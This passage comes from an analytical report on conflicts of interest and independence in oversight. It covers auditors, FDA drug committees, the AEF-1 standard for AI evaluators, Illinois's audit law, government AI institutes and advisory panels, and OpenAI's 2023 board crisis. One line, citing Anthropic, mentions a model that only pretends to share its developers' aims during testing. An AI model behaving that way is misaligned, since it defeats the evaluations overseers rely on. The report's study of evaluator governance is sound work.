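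The evidence for inspecting auditors is better than the evidence for banning them from selling other services. Because some countries refused to let the board's inspectors in, Lamoreaux (2016) could compare foreign auditors of US-listed companies who were open to inspection with those who were not. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. By contrast, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) found no consistent link between auditors' fees from other services and later corrections to clients' accounts. Clients that bought tax services from their auditor had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the business.

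Inspectors can develop conflicts of their own. Former staff of the oversight board who had joined the audit firm KPMG helped it obtain confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff training exams.

### The cost of rotating auditors

Congress considered requiring companies to change their audit firm, not just the partner in charge, every few years. In a 2003 Government Accountability Office study of the idea, nearly all of the largest audit firms estimated that the first year of auditing a new client would cost at least 20% more than later years. Audit firms had an obvious interest in that answer, but independent research also found problems in the early years. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more common in an auditor's first three years with a client than later,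 and found no increase in long relationships. That could be partly because troubled companies change auditors more often. Italy avoids this problem because it has long required companies to change audit firms at fixed intervals. Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that new auditors there worked about 17% more hours in the first year, but that the quality of the audited accounts was still lower in the first three years than later.

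Changing only the partner is cheaper, since the firm keeps its files and most of the team. In a study of Chinese companies, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors corrected clients' draft accounts more often in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. The model of a career with a known end predicts fewer corrections in the last year, but a departing partner apparently takes more care when a colleague is about to review the work. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), however, used the US oversight board's own data and found no decline in audit quality over a partner's five years and little benefit from the new partner's fresh look.

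AI evaluators have at least as much to learn about a company as auditors do. For them, the evidence favours keeping the same evaluation organisation and, every few years, changing the person who leads its work on a company. That person would know that a successor would soon see what she had overlooked.

### Federal officials and scarce experts

Section 208 of the US criminal code makes it a crime for an executive-branch official to take part in a matter that affects her own financial interests. The law also counts the interests of her spouse, her minor children, and any organisation that employs her or is negotiating with her about a job. A separate ethics rule covers non-financial ties. For example, an official should normally stand aside for a year from specific matters involving a former employer, unless her agency authorises her to take part.

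An official who appoints an expert to serve part-time on an advisory committee can waive the ban by certifying in writing that the need for her services outweighs the potential conflict. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks outside experts to vote on new medicines, has relied on such waivers. In 2007 Congress limited how many the agency could grant, but it lifted the limit in 2012 after complaints that the committees could not find enough qualified members. The FDA must still publish each waiver before the meeting, with the size of the interest and the reason for accepting it.

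A waiver is more demanding than disclosure alone, because someone other than the expert has to sign a statement that she is needed. But it is easy to abuse if the signer wants the committee to reach a particular answer.

### Votes at the Food and Drug Administration

Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) reviewed the records of 221 meetings that 16 FDA drug committees held between 2001 and 2004. At least one voter disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, and 28% of voters disclosed one, but only 1% of committee members recused themselves. About a fifth of the disclosed consulting arrangements were worth more than $10,000, and nearly a quarter of the contracts and grants exceeded $100,000.

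Lurie and colleagues compared ties with votes at the 76 product-specific meetings and found a weak relationship for some kinds of tie. Removing everyone with a conflict would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at most of these meetings, but would not have changed the majority at any of them.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) used a much larger set of records, covering 1,379 committee members over the 15 years to 2011, and separated ties to the drug's maker alone from ties to several firms. The table gives each group's odds of voting for the maker compared with members who had no ties. The last column converts these odds into percentages, assuming that a member with no ties had an even chance of voting in favour.

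| Member's ties | Odds compared with no ties | Chance of a favourable vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| To the drug's maker and its competitors | 1.16 (could be chance) | 54% |
| To the drug's maker only | 1.49 | 60% |
| A seat on an advisory board of the drug's maker only | 4.97 | 83% |

The two studies are consistent. If three members of a committee of twelve have ties only to the drug's maker, and each is 10 percentage points more likely to vote in favour, they add 0.3 of a vote on average. Few decisions are close enough for that to matter. However, a persuasive member can also sway others during the meeting, and removing that member's vote afterwards could miss most of this influence.

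Neither study shows that money changed anyone's mind. Companies may hire experts who already think well of their products, in which case that good opinion explains both the financial tie and the vote. This makes little difference to how a reader should interpret a vote, but it affects the remedy, because an expert who had always liked the drug would vote the same way after selling her shares or giving up her advisory seat.

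People with ties to several firms may be less biased because their interests partly cancel out, or because an expert in high demand risks less by displeasing one client. Either explanation would favour AI evaluators who work with several developers over those who depend on one. But the FDA's voters judged individual products, not how strict the rules for the whole industry should be, and competing companies may want the same answer to that question.

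Both studies also counted only ties that existed when people voted. Writing in *Science*, the journalist Charles Piller (2018) examined later funding to 107 physicians who had voted on medicines that the FDA approved. Forty of them later received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of those medicines or from competitors, and 26 received more than $100,000. Companies may have just wanted the leading specialists, and Piller's figures cannot show whether anybody expected the money when voting. Still, a rule about current ties can miss a large part of the financial relationship.

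### What AEF-1 requires

Twelve organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Transluce, belong to the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum published its first standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The standard covers much more than conflicts of interest. On access and method, Adan and colleagues write that it requires evaluators to have, at a minimum, open-ended freedom to query the model, enough computing power and time to explore, and control over what they test and how they present the results. An evaluator completes a checklist to show whether a particular evaluation met the conditions.

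Several clauses concern independence. Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Section 2.4 requires that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". More specific questions follow, including whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

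Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these clauses are full of loopholes and that the standard ignores decades of work on conflicts of interest in medicine. The table shows the clauses and Bak-Coleman's criticisms alongside rules from elsewhere.

| Tie | AEF-1 | A rule from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Current employment | Specific question about work for the developer or a direct competitor | Federal officials must stand aside from matters that affect an outside employer |
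| Recent employment | No specific question | The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant |
| Pending job offer | No specific question | Section 208 treats a prospective employer's interests as the official's own |
| Family ties | Covers direct shareholdings of a spouse, equivalent partner or dependant, but has no specific question about a sibling's shares | The federal ethics rule extends to the interests of anyone in the official's household |
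| Ownership by a competitor | The evaluator must disclose the stake, but section 2.2 prohibits control only by the developer under evaluation | US heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing product's maker discuss a recommendation but not vote on it |
| Donors' stakes in AI companies | No duty to disclose them, according to Bak-Coleman | METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies |
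| Future access | No protection, according to Bak-Coleman | Independent directors, not managers, choose and dismiss a listed company's auditor |

The gap on job offers is the hardest to defend. Bak-Coleman points to an assessment of Anthropic during which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The checklist correctly recorded that nobody on the team worked for Anthropic at the time. A federal employee in the same position would have had to stand aside or get a waiver. The public knows about the talks because METR, which carried out the assessment, disclosed them in its report. The general duty in section 2.4 can therefore work where the specific questions do not. But a less scrupulous evaluator could answer every question truthfully and leave such talks out.

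The clause on control has a similar weakness. Section 2.2 would let an AI company control the organisation that evaluates its main rival, as long as the evaluator disclosed the stake. Bak-Coleman's example is the interpretability company Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested in 2025 and which OpenAI chose as an assessor in November 2026. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The AI Evaluator Forum has since gone further than its standard, but only in an open letter. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for embedded evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs, which would exclude control by a rival. It also opposes other significant business between evaluators and AI companies, a condition similar to the ban on selling services to audit clients.

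No checklist for a single evaluation can solve the problem of an evaluator needing future access. Charnock and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on access rights before a review begins, so that a developer cannot restrict access when the findings become unwelcome. That protects the current review, but the developer can still decline to invite the evaluator back. In its letter, the Forum asks for protection from retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Only the companies, donors or lawmakers can provide these.

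### Members' own policies

Bak-Coleman reports only one reply. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), an earlier post, criticised the Forum's members for their links to AI companies and to the same group of donors, and people involved in the project responded by pointing to AEF-1.

A fairer test of the Forum would include the policies its members write under section 2.3, some of which are stricter than the checklist. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* requires staff to report potential conflicts. At a minimum, Transluce recuses people from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse or dependant. Transluce also publishes the share of its revenue that comes from people who work at AI companies, which was 38% in 2025. METR does not accept donations from such people.

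METR's policy also contains a broader test, which Bak-Coleman quotes with approval. Staff must ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. This would cover a sibling's shares or a conversation about a job without mentioning either. Its weakness is that METR's own staff apply it, and people who are sure of their own honesty may expect outsiders to trust them too. Specific questions are easier to evade but harder to answer wrongly in good faith. Evaluators would do best to use both, and the Forum could add the missing questions to AEF-1 without making it much longer.

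### The shortage of qualified people

A serious argument for looser rules is that most people who know how to test a frontier model learned at an AI company or alongside people who work at one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks evaluators to understand how tests can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Few people have much practical experience with such failures. A four-year gap modelled on the *PNAS* rule would exclude many of them, and those who qualified would have spent those years away from the newest systems. Congress faced a milder version of this problem at the FDA and relaxed its limits.

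The FDA figures allow a rough estimate of when an expert with a tie is more useful than a less skilled person without one. Suppose, as with the two hypothetical panels, that the best expert finds nine in ten serious flaws and the best available person without ties finds half. The expert is then more useful unless she softens more than four in nine of her findings. In the FDA table, a tie to the maker alone cut the chance of an unfavourable vote from 50% to 40%, or by a fifth. An AI expert who softened a fifth of her findings would still report 72% of the flaws. A seat on the maker's advisory board cut the chance by about two-thirds, and an expert who softened that share of her findings would report only about 30% of the flaws, fewer than the less skilled person. Nobody knows whether AI evaluators would behave like physicians on a drug committee, and the gap in skill is invented. But the estimate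 suggests that banning all ties would do harm where experts are very scarce, and that ignoring the closest ties would also do harm.

A shortage of experts also doesn't justify AEF-1's omissions on disclosure. Having to report a job that ended last year, or a donor's shares, excludes nobody. An evaluator in talks about a job could postpone either the talks or her part in the report, and the field would lose her for only a few weeks. If an expert with a strong tie is irreplaceable, an evaluation organisation could follow the heart associations and let her design and run the tests while somebody else writes the conclusion about risk. It could also copy the FDA's waivers by publishing a signed explanation of why nobody else could do the work.

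### Auditor independence under Illinois's SB 315

Illinois has put some of these principles into law. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires yearly audits, beginning in 2028, of whether large frontier developers comply with the Act. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

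According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, a developer may not use an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer can pay for the audit, but no payment can depend on the result. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that this fee is the only financial interest the law permits between them.

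This rule is stricter than AEF-1 on shareholdings, because it prohibits them instead of requiring disclosure. But the prohibition applies to the developer and its own auditor, so a rival developer's stake in the auditor does not seem to violate it. It is also unclear whether a job offer to one of the auditor's staff would count as a financial interest between the two organisations. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories did under Gujarat's old rules.

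Illinois has few ways to find out whether an auditor was lenient. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit reports, although developers must keep them for as long as they deploy the model and for five years afterwards. The inspectors introduced after Enron could read an audit firm's working papers and judge whether the auditor had done the work. Illinois could give a state agency the same power over AI auditors.

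## Advisory panels and government institutes after their members leave

Conflict-of-interest rules govern who may sit on an oversight body, but they don't keep members there or preserve their work after they leave. Few researchers have followed large samples of panels from creation to closure, so most of the evidence comes from the histories of individual bodies. The table compares eight of these bodies.

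| Body | Who appointed its members | Who could dismiss them | What it could do without that party's consent | What remained after people left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's Science Advisory Committee, 1957–1973 | The president | The president | Study a question, but not publish the answer | Former members' testimony and, from 1976, a science office created by law |
| US vaccine advisory committee, since 1964 | The health secretary | The health secretary | Vote in public and list the vaccines one federal programme buys | Its older guidance, which medical associations kept up |
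| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, since 1988 | Governments elect the leaders, who choose the authors | Governments, acting together | Settle the text of its main reports | The whole organisation |
| Google's external AI council, 2019 | Google | Google | Nothing, since it never met | Nothing |
| Axon's AI ethics board, 2018–2022 | Axon | Axon | Publish reports and object in public | A promise about face recognition, for a few years |
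| US Homeland Security AI board, 2024–2025 | The homeland security secretary | The homeland security secretary | Give advice | A voluntary framework |
| US AI institute, since 2023 | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | Test models that developers agreed to share | Testing agreements, under a new name |
| UK AI institute, since 2023 | The science department | The science department, within civil service rules | Test models that developers agreed to share | Most of the organisation, under a new name |

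In all of the eight cases except the climate panel, a single government or company could both choose the members and close the body.

### Nixon and the scientists

President Eisenhower brought the President's Science Advisory Committee into the White House in 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. According to *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, the committee's main purpose was to check the sometimes self-serving recommendations that government agencies sent to the president. Many of its early members had earned their reputations through wartime work on radar and the atomic bomb.

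The committee's relations with President Nixon broke down over two expensive projects. The first was Safeguard, a missile defence system that Nixon asked Congress to fund in 1969. He made it known that he relied on the Defense Department, not the committee, for technical judgements. Stever (2002), in *In War and Peace*, recalls that former members and science advisers then criticised the plan in Congress one after another. Safeguard survived in the Senate only because the vice-president broke a tie. The second project was a supersonic airliner. Richard Garwin, a physicist on the committee, led a confidential review that opposed it, and he later testified to Congress, as he notes in *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”*. Congress stopped the funding in 1971. The public saw the review only months later, after a lawsuit.

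Secrecy also let officials misdescribe the advice they had received. During the missile debate, the Pentagon's head of research cited an expert committee's report in support of Safeguard. Sidney Drell, a member of the committee, replied that it had never made the recommendations the official attributed to it, as Primack and von Hippel recount in *Advice and Dissent*. Because the government had no duty to publish the report, readers without access to it had to decide whom to believe by reputation instead of checking the text.

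In late 1972 President Nixon's science advisory committee met to discuss how to improve its relations with him, and learned that he was disbanding it. *White House science advice rerouted through new channels*, a news item in *Physics Today*, gave the official explanation that the White House science office had done its job so well that government agencies could now coordinate their own research. The Federation of American Scientists thought the members had been punished for their candour. Stever, who directed the National Science Foundation and inherited part of the work, thinks the dispute over missiles is too simple an explanation. The National Security Council had taken over the subjects on which the scientists had built their reputation, and their new subjects, such as car emissions, seldom had a clear technical answer, so the committee had lost much of its influence before Nixon closed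 it.

Congress had 60 days to object to the closure of the science office but did not. Stever tried to recruit the office's staff, but few would come. In 1976 Congress created a new White House science office by law, and it still exists. The law has done less to protect the office's influence, since President Trump left the director's post empty for almost two years after taking office in 2017. A standing committee of scientists reporting to the president did not return until 1990.

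### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends which vaccines Americans should get and when. Once the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopts a recommendation, most private insurers must cover the vaccine. A separate law lets the committee itself list the vaccines that the government buys for roughly half of American children. Members serve staggered four-year terms.

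On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longstanding critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the vaccine advisory committee, ACIP. He said he wanted to restore public trust and remove conflicts of interest, but CIDRAP reported in *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* that his statementkept to general terms and named no conflicts among the dismissed members. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found in 2025 that only about 6% of the committee's members had reported a financial conflict at a typical meeting since 2016.

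Kennedy's department also justified the removals, BioWorld reported, by complaining that 13 of the members had joined only the year before and that their terms would have kept the administration from choosing a majority until 2028. Staggered terms are meant to prevent a new government from choosing a majority at once, but without removal protection they delayed him by less than four months.

Two days later Kennedy named eight replacements, and CIDRAP's *RFK announces new ACIP members, including vaccine critics* describes some of them as vaccine sceptics. The new committee weakened its recommendations on COVID-19 shots and on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns. In January 2026 the CDC, which is part of Kennedy's department, cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children. It bypassed the usual advisory process, according to SSRS's *A new poll shows who Americans trust over the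 CDC*, even though Kennedy had chosen the committee's members.

The rule that eventually constrained Kennedy governed appointments rather than dismissals. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires panels to be balanced, and in March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy found that Kennedy had broken it and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that Murphy barred 13 appointees from serving, set aside the new committee's votes and blocked the January cuts. The government appealed only the bar on the appointees. At a hearing in October, the appeal court's chief judge complained that Murphy had not explained his authority to impose it.

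Murphy's order came nine months after the dismissals and did not reinstate the old members. By the October hearing the committee had not met since March and could not issue recommendations on that winter's flu shots. Anyone drafting rules for an AI overseer should therefore decide in advance who does the work while a court considers whether the appointments were lawful. The simplest answer is to let the previous members stay until successors are properly appointed.

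Polls show that trust in federal vaccine advice fell over the same period.

| Poll | What people trusted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | The CDC's information on public health | 67% (February 2025) | 60% (February 2026) |
| Harvard and the de Beaumont Foundation | The CDC's recommendations | 77% (April 2025) | 50% (2026) |
| Axios and Ipsos | Federal recommendations on childhood vaccines | 71% (June 2025) | 60% (March 2026) |

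None of these polls asked about the committee by name, and the dismissals are only one possible cause of the decline. Confidence in the CDC had already dropped from 76% to 67% in the year before February 2025, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). Its next clear fall came in December 2025, when the hepatitis B advice changed. This timing is only weak evidence that people reacted more to the new advice than to the loss of the old advisers, because confidence in the Food and Drug Administration fell in the same month. Question order may explain part of the 27-point drop in the Harvard poll. *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* (Grabenstein, 2026) quotes another pollster's warning that two openly political questions came just before the question about trust. The Harvard poll also found that trust rose slightly among Republicans, from 63%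 to 67%.

The committee's earlier advice remained in use after its members left because another organisation took it up. The American Academy of Pediatrics continued to recommend the hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. In the Annenberg survey, 42% of people said they would follow the academy's advice if it disagreed with the CDC's, and 11% said they would follow the CDC's. The main association of health insurers also promised to cover the vaccines on the old list until the end of 2026. AI oversight has few bodies that, like the academy, have their own members, income and expertise and could continue an overseer's work if a government replaced the overseer.

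### Why the climate panel outlasted its chairs

The 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Critics also questioned the advice its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, gave to banks and energy companies, although he said the fees went to his research institute. In 2010 the United Nations and the IPCC asked a council of the world's science academies to review the panel's procedures.

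The reviewers found that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders and authors, and thought the twelve-year limit on a chair's service was too long. In 2011 the IPCC adopted a policy requiring people to declare their interests before taking up a post. It also normally limited leaders to one term in the same office, and set up an executive committee to act between full meetings. Pachauri remained chair, as the governments evidently found it easier to agree on rules for future chairs than to remove him.

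Rajendra Pachauri, chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), resigned in February 2015 after a colleague accused him of sexual harassment, which he denied. A vice-chair took over until governments elected a new chair that October, and the panel's work continued. Hundreds of authors write its reports under published procedures, so little of the knowledge in them depends on the chair. In January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving the IPCC. An alliance of American universities had already begun to nominate authors when the government did not.

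The IPCC's policy separates conflicts of interest from bias. Strong opinions on climate change do not count as a conflict of interest, and the IPCC deals with them by choosing author teams with a range of views. The same distinction would be useful in AI evaluation, where many of the best-qualified people have firm views about how dangerous AI is.

However, the IPCC would be a poor model for a body that has to decide quickly, because it takes years to write a report and governments approve the summary line by line. More than 190 governments share control of the IPCC, which protects it from any one of them. An advisory panel to a single AI company lacks that protection because it has only one sponsor.

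### Two company panels and a federal board

In March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on questions such as face recognition and fairness. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the head of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google closed the council nine days after announcing it, before its first meeting.

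The dispute was about legitimacy as much as trustworthiness. Google's defenders could argue that a council with no conservatives would not represent the public, while the petitioners could argue that no one had authorised Google to decide who represents the public. Google had published little about the council except its members' names and a plan for four meetings, so critics judged it by its members. Published membership criteria, applied by an outside body, would probably not have prevented the petition, but they would have given Google some way to answer it other than keeping James or closing the council.

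Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, gave its ethics board more to do. In 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was too unreliable for body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. In 2022 Axon consulted the board about a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, and the members voted eight to four against. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, without having put this much larger plan through the board's usual review.

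Nine of the twelve members resigned, including Miles Brundage, who was later lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*. As the resignations became public, Axon said it was pausing the project. The resignations probably contributed to the pause, but nobody can say how much, because the plan had also met with wide public criticism.

Axon later set up a new advisory council and again chose its members. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada began testing Axon body cameras that compare people's faces with a watch list of several thousand names. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had sat on the old board, objected that the company was going ahead without enough public debate or outside vetting. Accuracy had improved since 2019, so the old board might also have changed its mind. But Axon's promise had not included a test the technology had to pass or said who would judge the result, so once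 the board left, Axon alone made the decision.

The Department of Homeland Security announced its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024. The members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with academics, civil rights leaders and elected officials. The homeland security secretary chose them and chaired the meetings. That November, the board published a framework on who should be responsible for what when AI runs power grids, water systems and other essential services. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the department ended the membership of everyone on its advisory committees.

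None of the famous members could prevent this, and few had much reason to try, since the companies had other ways to reach the new administration. A different committee affected by the same order was investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone networks, and it never issued a report. The loss was greater there because a half-finished investigation is much less than half as useful as a finished one. An AI panel that investigates accidents would benefit more from a rule that members stay until they finish any open case than from having more distinguished members.

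### The American AI institute

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. No statute gave it a purpose, powers or a budget of its own. In October 2024 more than 60 companies and other organisations, including several AI developers, asked Congress to make it permanent. Congress did not do so before the administration changed.

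The AI safety institute at NIST had no statute and no track record, so it had to rely on its people, and its first public dispute was over an appointment. In March 2024 the technology site VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. He had helped to invent the standard method of training models from human feedback, and had founded the research centre from which METR grew. The staff reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good, and many of its members give high priority to catastrophic risks from AI.

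The department appointed him head of AI safety in April anyway, and he gave up his seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He later took a role at OpenAI. Under the IPCC's distinction between conflict of interest and bias, the seat was a conflict of interest, and giving it up was the right remedy. His opinions about risk were a possible bias, which the institute could have addressed by having people with different expectations design or review the tests, while keeping his expertise.

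That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release. The director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a remit more focused on national security and American competitiveness. The agreements lasted, and in September 2025 both companies described continuing work with CAISI's testers to find weaknesses in their products. Kelly's departure and the new name therefore harmed the testing less than an outsider might have expected, perhaps because the companies found the testing useful.

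The centre's leadership has since been unstable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, held the top post for less than a week in 2026, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months without giving a public reason. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, noted that this left the centre without a permanent head. Arvind Raman took over as acting director, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Raman, formerly dean of engineering at Purdue University, had only just become director of NIST.

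Since Kelly's appointment in February 2024, three directors have left in under three years. That is about one a year, the same rate as at Argentina's central bank in the 1980s. Three departures are too few to show why directors leave, but a developer negotiating access with a director can reasonably expect to outlast them.

The centre's place in government is also uncertain. In October 2026 President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his "AI czar". Clayton will lead a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). The group could strengthen the centre by acting on its test results, or it could take over the decisions through which those results have an effect. *Slaughter* limits how far Congress can protect the centre's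 director, but Congress could still write the centre's duties and budget into law, which would also bind an acting director.

### The British AI institute

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. The taskforce's first chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had recently warned in the *Financial Times* against a race to build "God-like AI". When he arrived, the science department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI. The taskforce assembled an advisory board that included Paul Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world. It measured its early progress partly by its researchers' combined experience, reporting 50 years in September 2023 and 150 by the end of October. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November.

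This heavy reliance on personal reputations made sense at first. The taskforce had no power to make companies share their models, and good researchers would be more willing to leave well-paid jobs to join colleagues they respected. A company is also more likely to share an unreleased model with people who can keep it secure and learn something useful about it.

Hogarth had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic. The government announced that he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (the large general-purpose systems the taskforce would study) or safety tools for them. This was stricter than disclosure or recusal, and rightly so, because a chair who recused himself from every matter affecting Anthropic would have been of little use. But the condition as announced did not cover holdings in companies that use foundation models, and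 investors in those companies may also gain or lose from how strictly the government treats the companies that make the models.

The institute kept its chair and most of its work when the governing party changed in July 2024. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. They could do this without a vote in Parliament because the institute is part of the science department and has no statute of its own. Its access to models depends on agreements with developers.

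By the end of 2025, the interim director of the UK AI Security Institute was Adam Beaumont, who came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its chief scientist was Geoffrey Irving, whom it had recruited from Google DeepMind. Beaumont was much less well known than the people who had launched the institute, but by then it had published results that outsiders could judge. It had also publicly released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which other evaluators could keep using even if a minister closed the institute.

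The British and American institutes had much the same legal weakness, so the law does not explain why the British one was steadier. A larger and more secure budget probably helped, as did the lack of sharp disagreement between the main British parties, but neither binds future ministers.

### What a resignation tells outsiders

Like the scientist in the hypothetical case, members of a weak panel can threaten to resign, but they can carry out the threat only once. The economist Albert Hirschman observed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the possibility of leaving can make people's arguments more effective while they stay. Members who leave lose access to confidential information, so their later warnings rest on what they knew when they left.

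How much the public learns from a resignation depends on what the person leaving can say about it. The nine Axon members resigned together and published their reasons, including that they had voted against a far smaller trial, so readers could rule out coincidence. Fall gave no reason, so he could have left because of political pressure, a better offer or a family illness. The resignation threats at NIST were anonymous and did not stop Christiano's appointment.

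Resigning with a clear warning may change little if the company or government doesn't need the approval of the people who hear it. In August 2025 the White House dismissed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, who said that Kennedy had wanted her to approve the vaccine committee's recommendations in advance, which he denied. Several senior CDC officials resigned in protest and explained why at length, but the committee still voted to change the hepatitis B advice that December. Axon was more exposed to public pressure, since it sells to city governments that answer to voters and depends on being able to recruit engineers.

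Resignations also change the balance of opinion on the body that remains, because the members who object most strongly have the most reason to leave. If a board opposed a project by eight to four and five of the eight opponents left, the remaining members would favour it by four to three. The company could then truthfully announce that its ethics board supported the project. Critics who resign one or two at a time over a year may unintentionally produce this result, so they would do better to leave together or not at all.

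Under US financial regulations, a listed company that changes its auditor must report within four business days whether the two disagreed about the accounts. The departing auditor must then write a letter stating whether the company's description is right, and the company must publish the letter. A similar rule for AI overseers would impose little burden. The developer would have to announce a member's departure and any unresolved disagreement within a few days. The member could correct the announcement despite any confidentiality agreement, but would leave out technical details that could help an attacker. Members who left for ordinary reasons would say so, which would make it harder for a company to pass off a protest as a routine change.

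### What these cases leave out

These cases probably make advisory panels look weaker than they are. Most of the bodies are well known because something went wrong. A panel that persuades a company to drop a dangerous feature rarely makes the news, and both sides may have promised to keep the advice confidential. Axon's board held back face recognition in 2019, and the public knows this only because the board published its reports. Some successes leave no record even inside the company, because engineers who expect an objection may never propose the product.

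Panels that fail quietly go unrecorded, as do those that succeed quietly. A panel can meet twice a year, approve everything and lapse when its chair retires without attracting attention. Nobody knows whether such panels outnumber the quiet successes.

The cases are also too alike to show how much protection from removal helps. Seven of the eight bodies depended on a single sponsor, and the eighth differs from them in size, speed and subject as well as control. Four of the seven belonged to the US federal government, and the same change of administration harmed three of those four.

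A fairer test would start with every panel created in a given period, including the uneventful ones. The US government publishes a database of its advisory committees, about a thousand at any time, with their members, costs, meetings and closing dates. Researchers could use it to compare committees created by statute with those created by an official's decision, measuring how long each kind lasts after a change of president and how many of its members stay. No such list exists for the panels that advise AI companies. The companies could start one by publishing when each panel began, who sat on it, what it recommended and whether they followed the advice.

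## The bodies that oversee OpenAI and Anthropic from within

A company's directors can dismiss its chief executive, while Axon's advisers could only object in public. OpenAI's board used that power in November 2023 and reversed its decision within days. OpenAI now also relies on a committee with a narrower power, which is to hold back a single model. Anthropic lets people who own no shares in the company choose most of its directors. Both arrangements look strong in law, but OpenAI's board also looked strong in law before it reversed the dismissal.

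### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a company that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to the mission of building AI that benefits humanity. Investors had no seats on the board and no vote on its members, although Microsoft alone had committed about $13 billion. By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

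On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*) but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Four days after the dismissal, Altman had a deal to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined.

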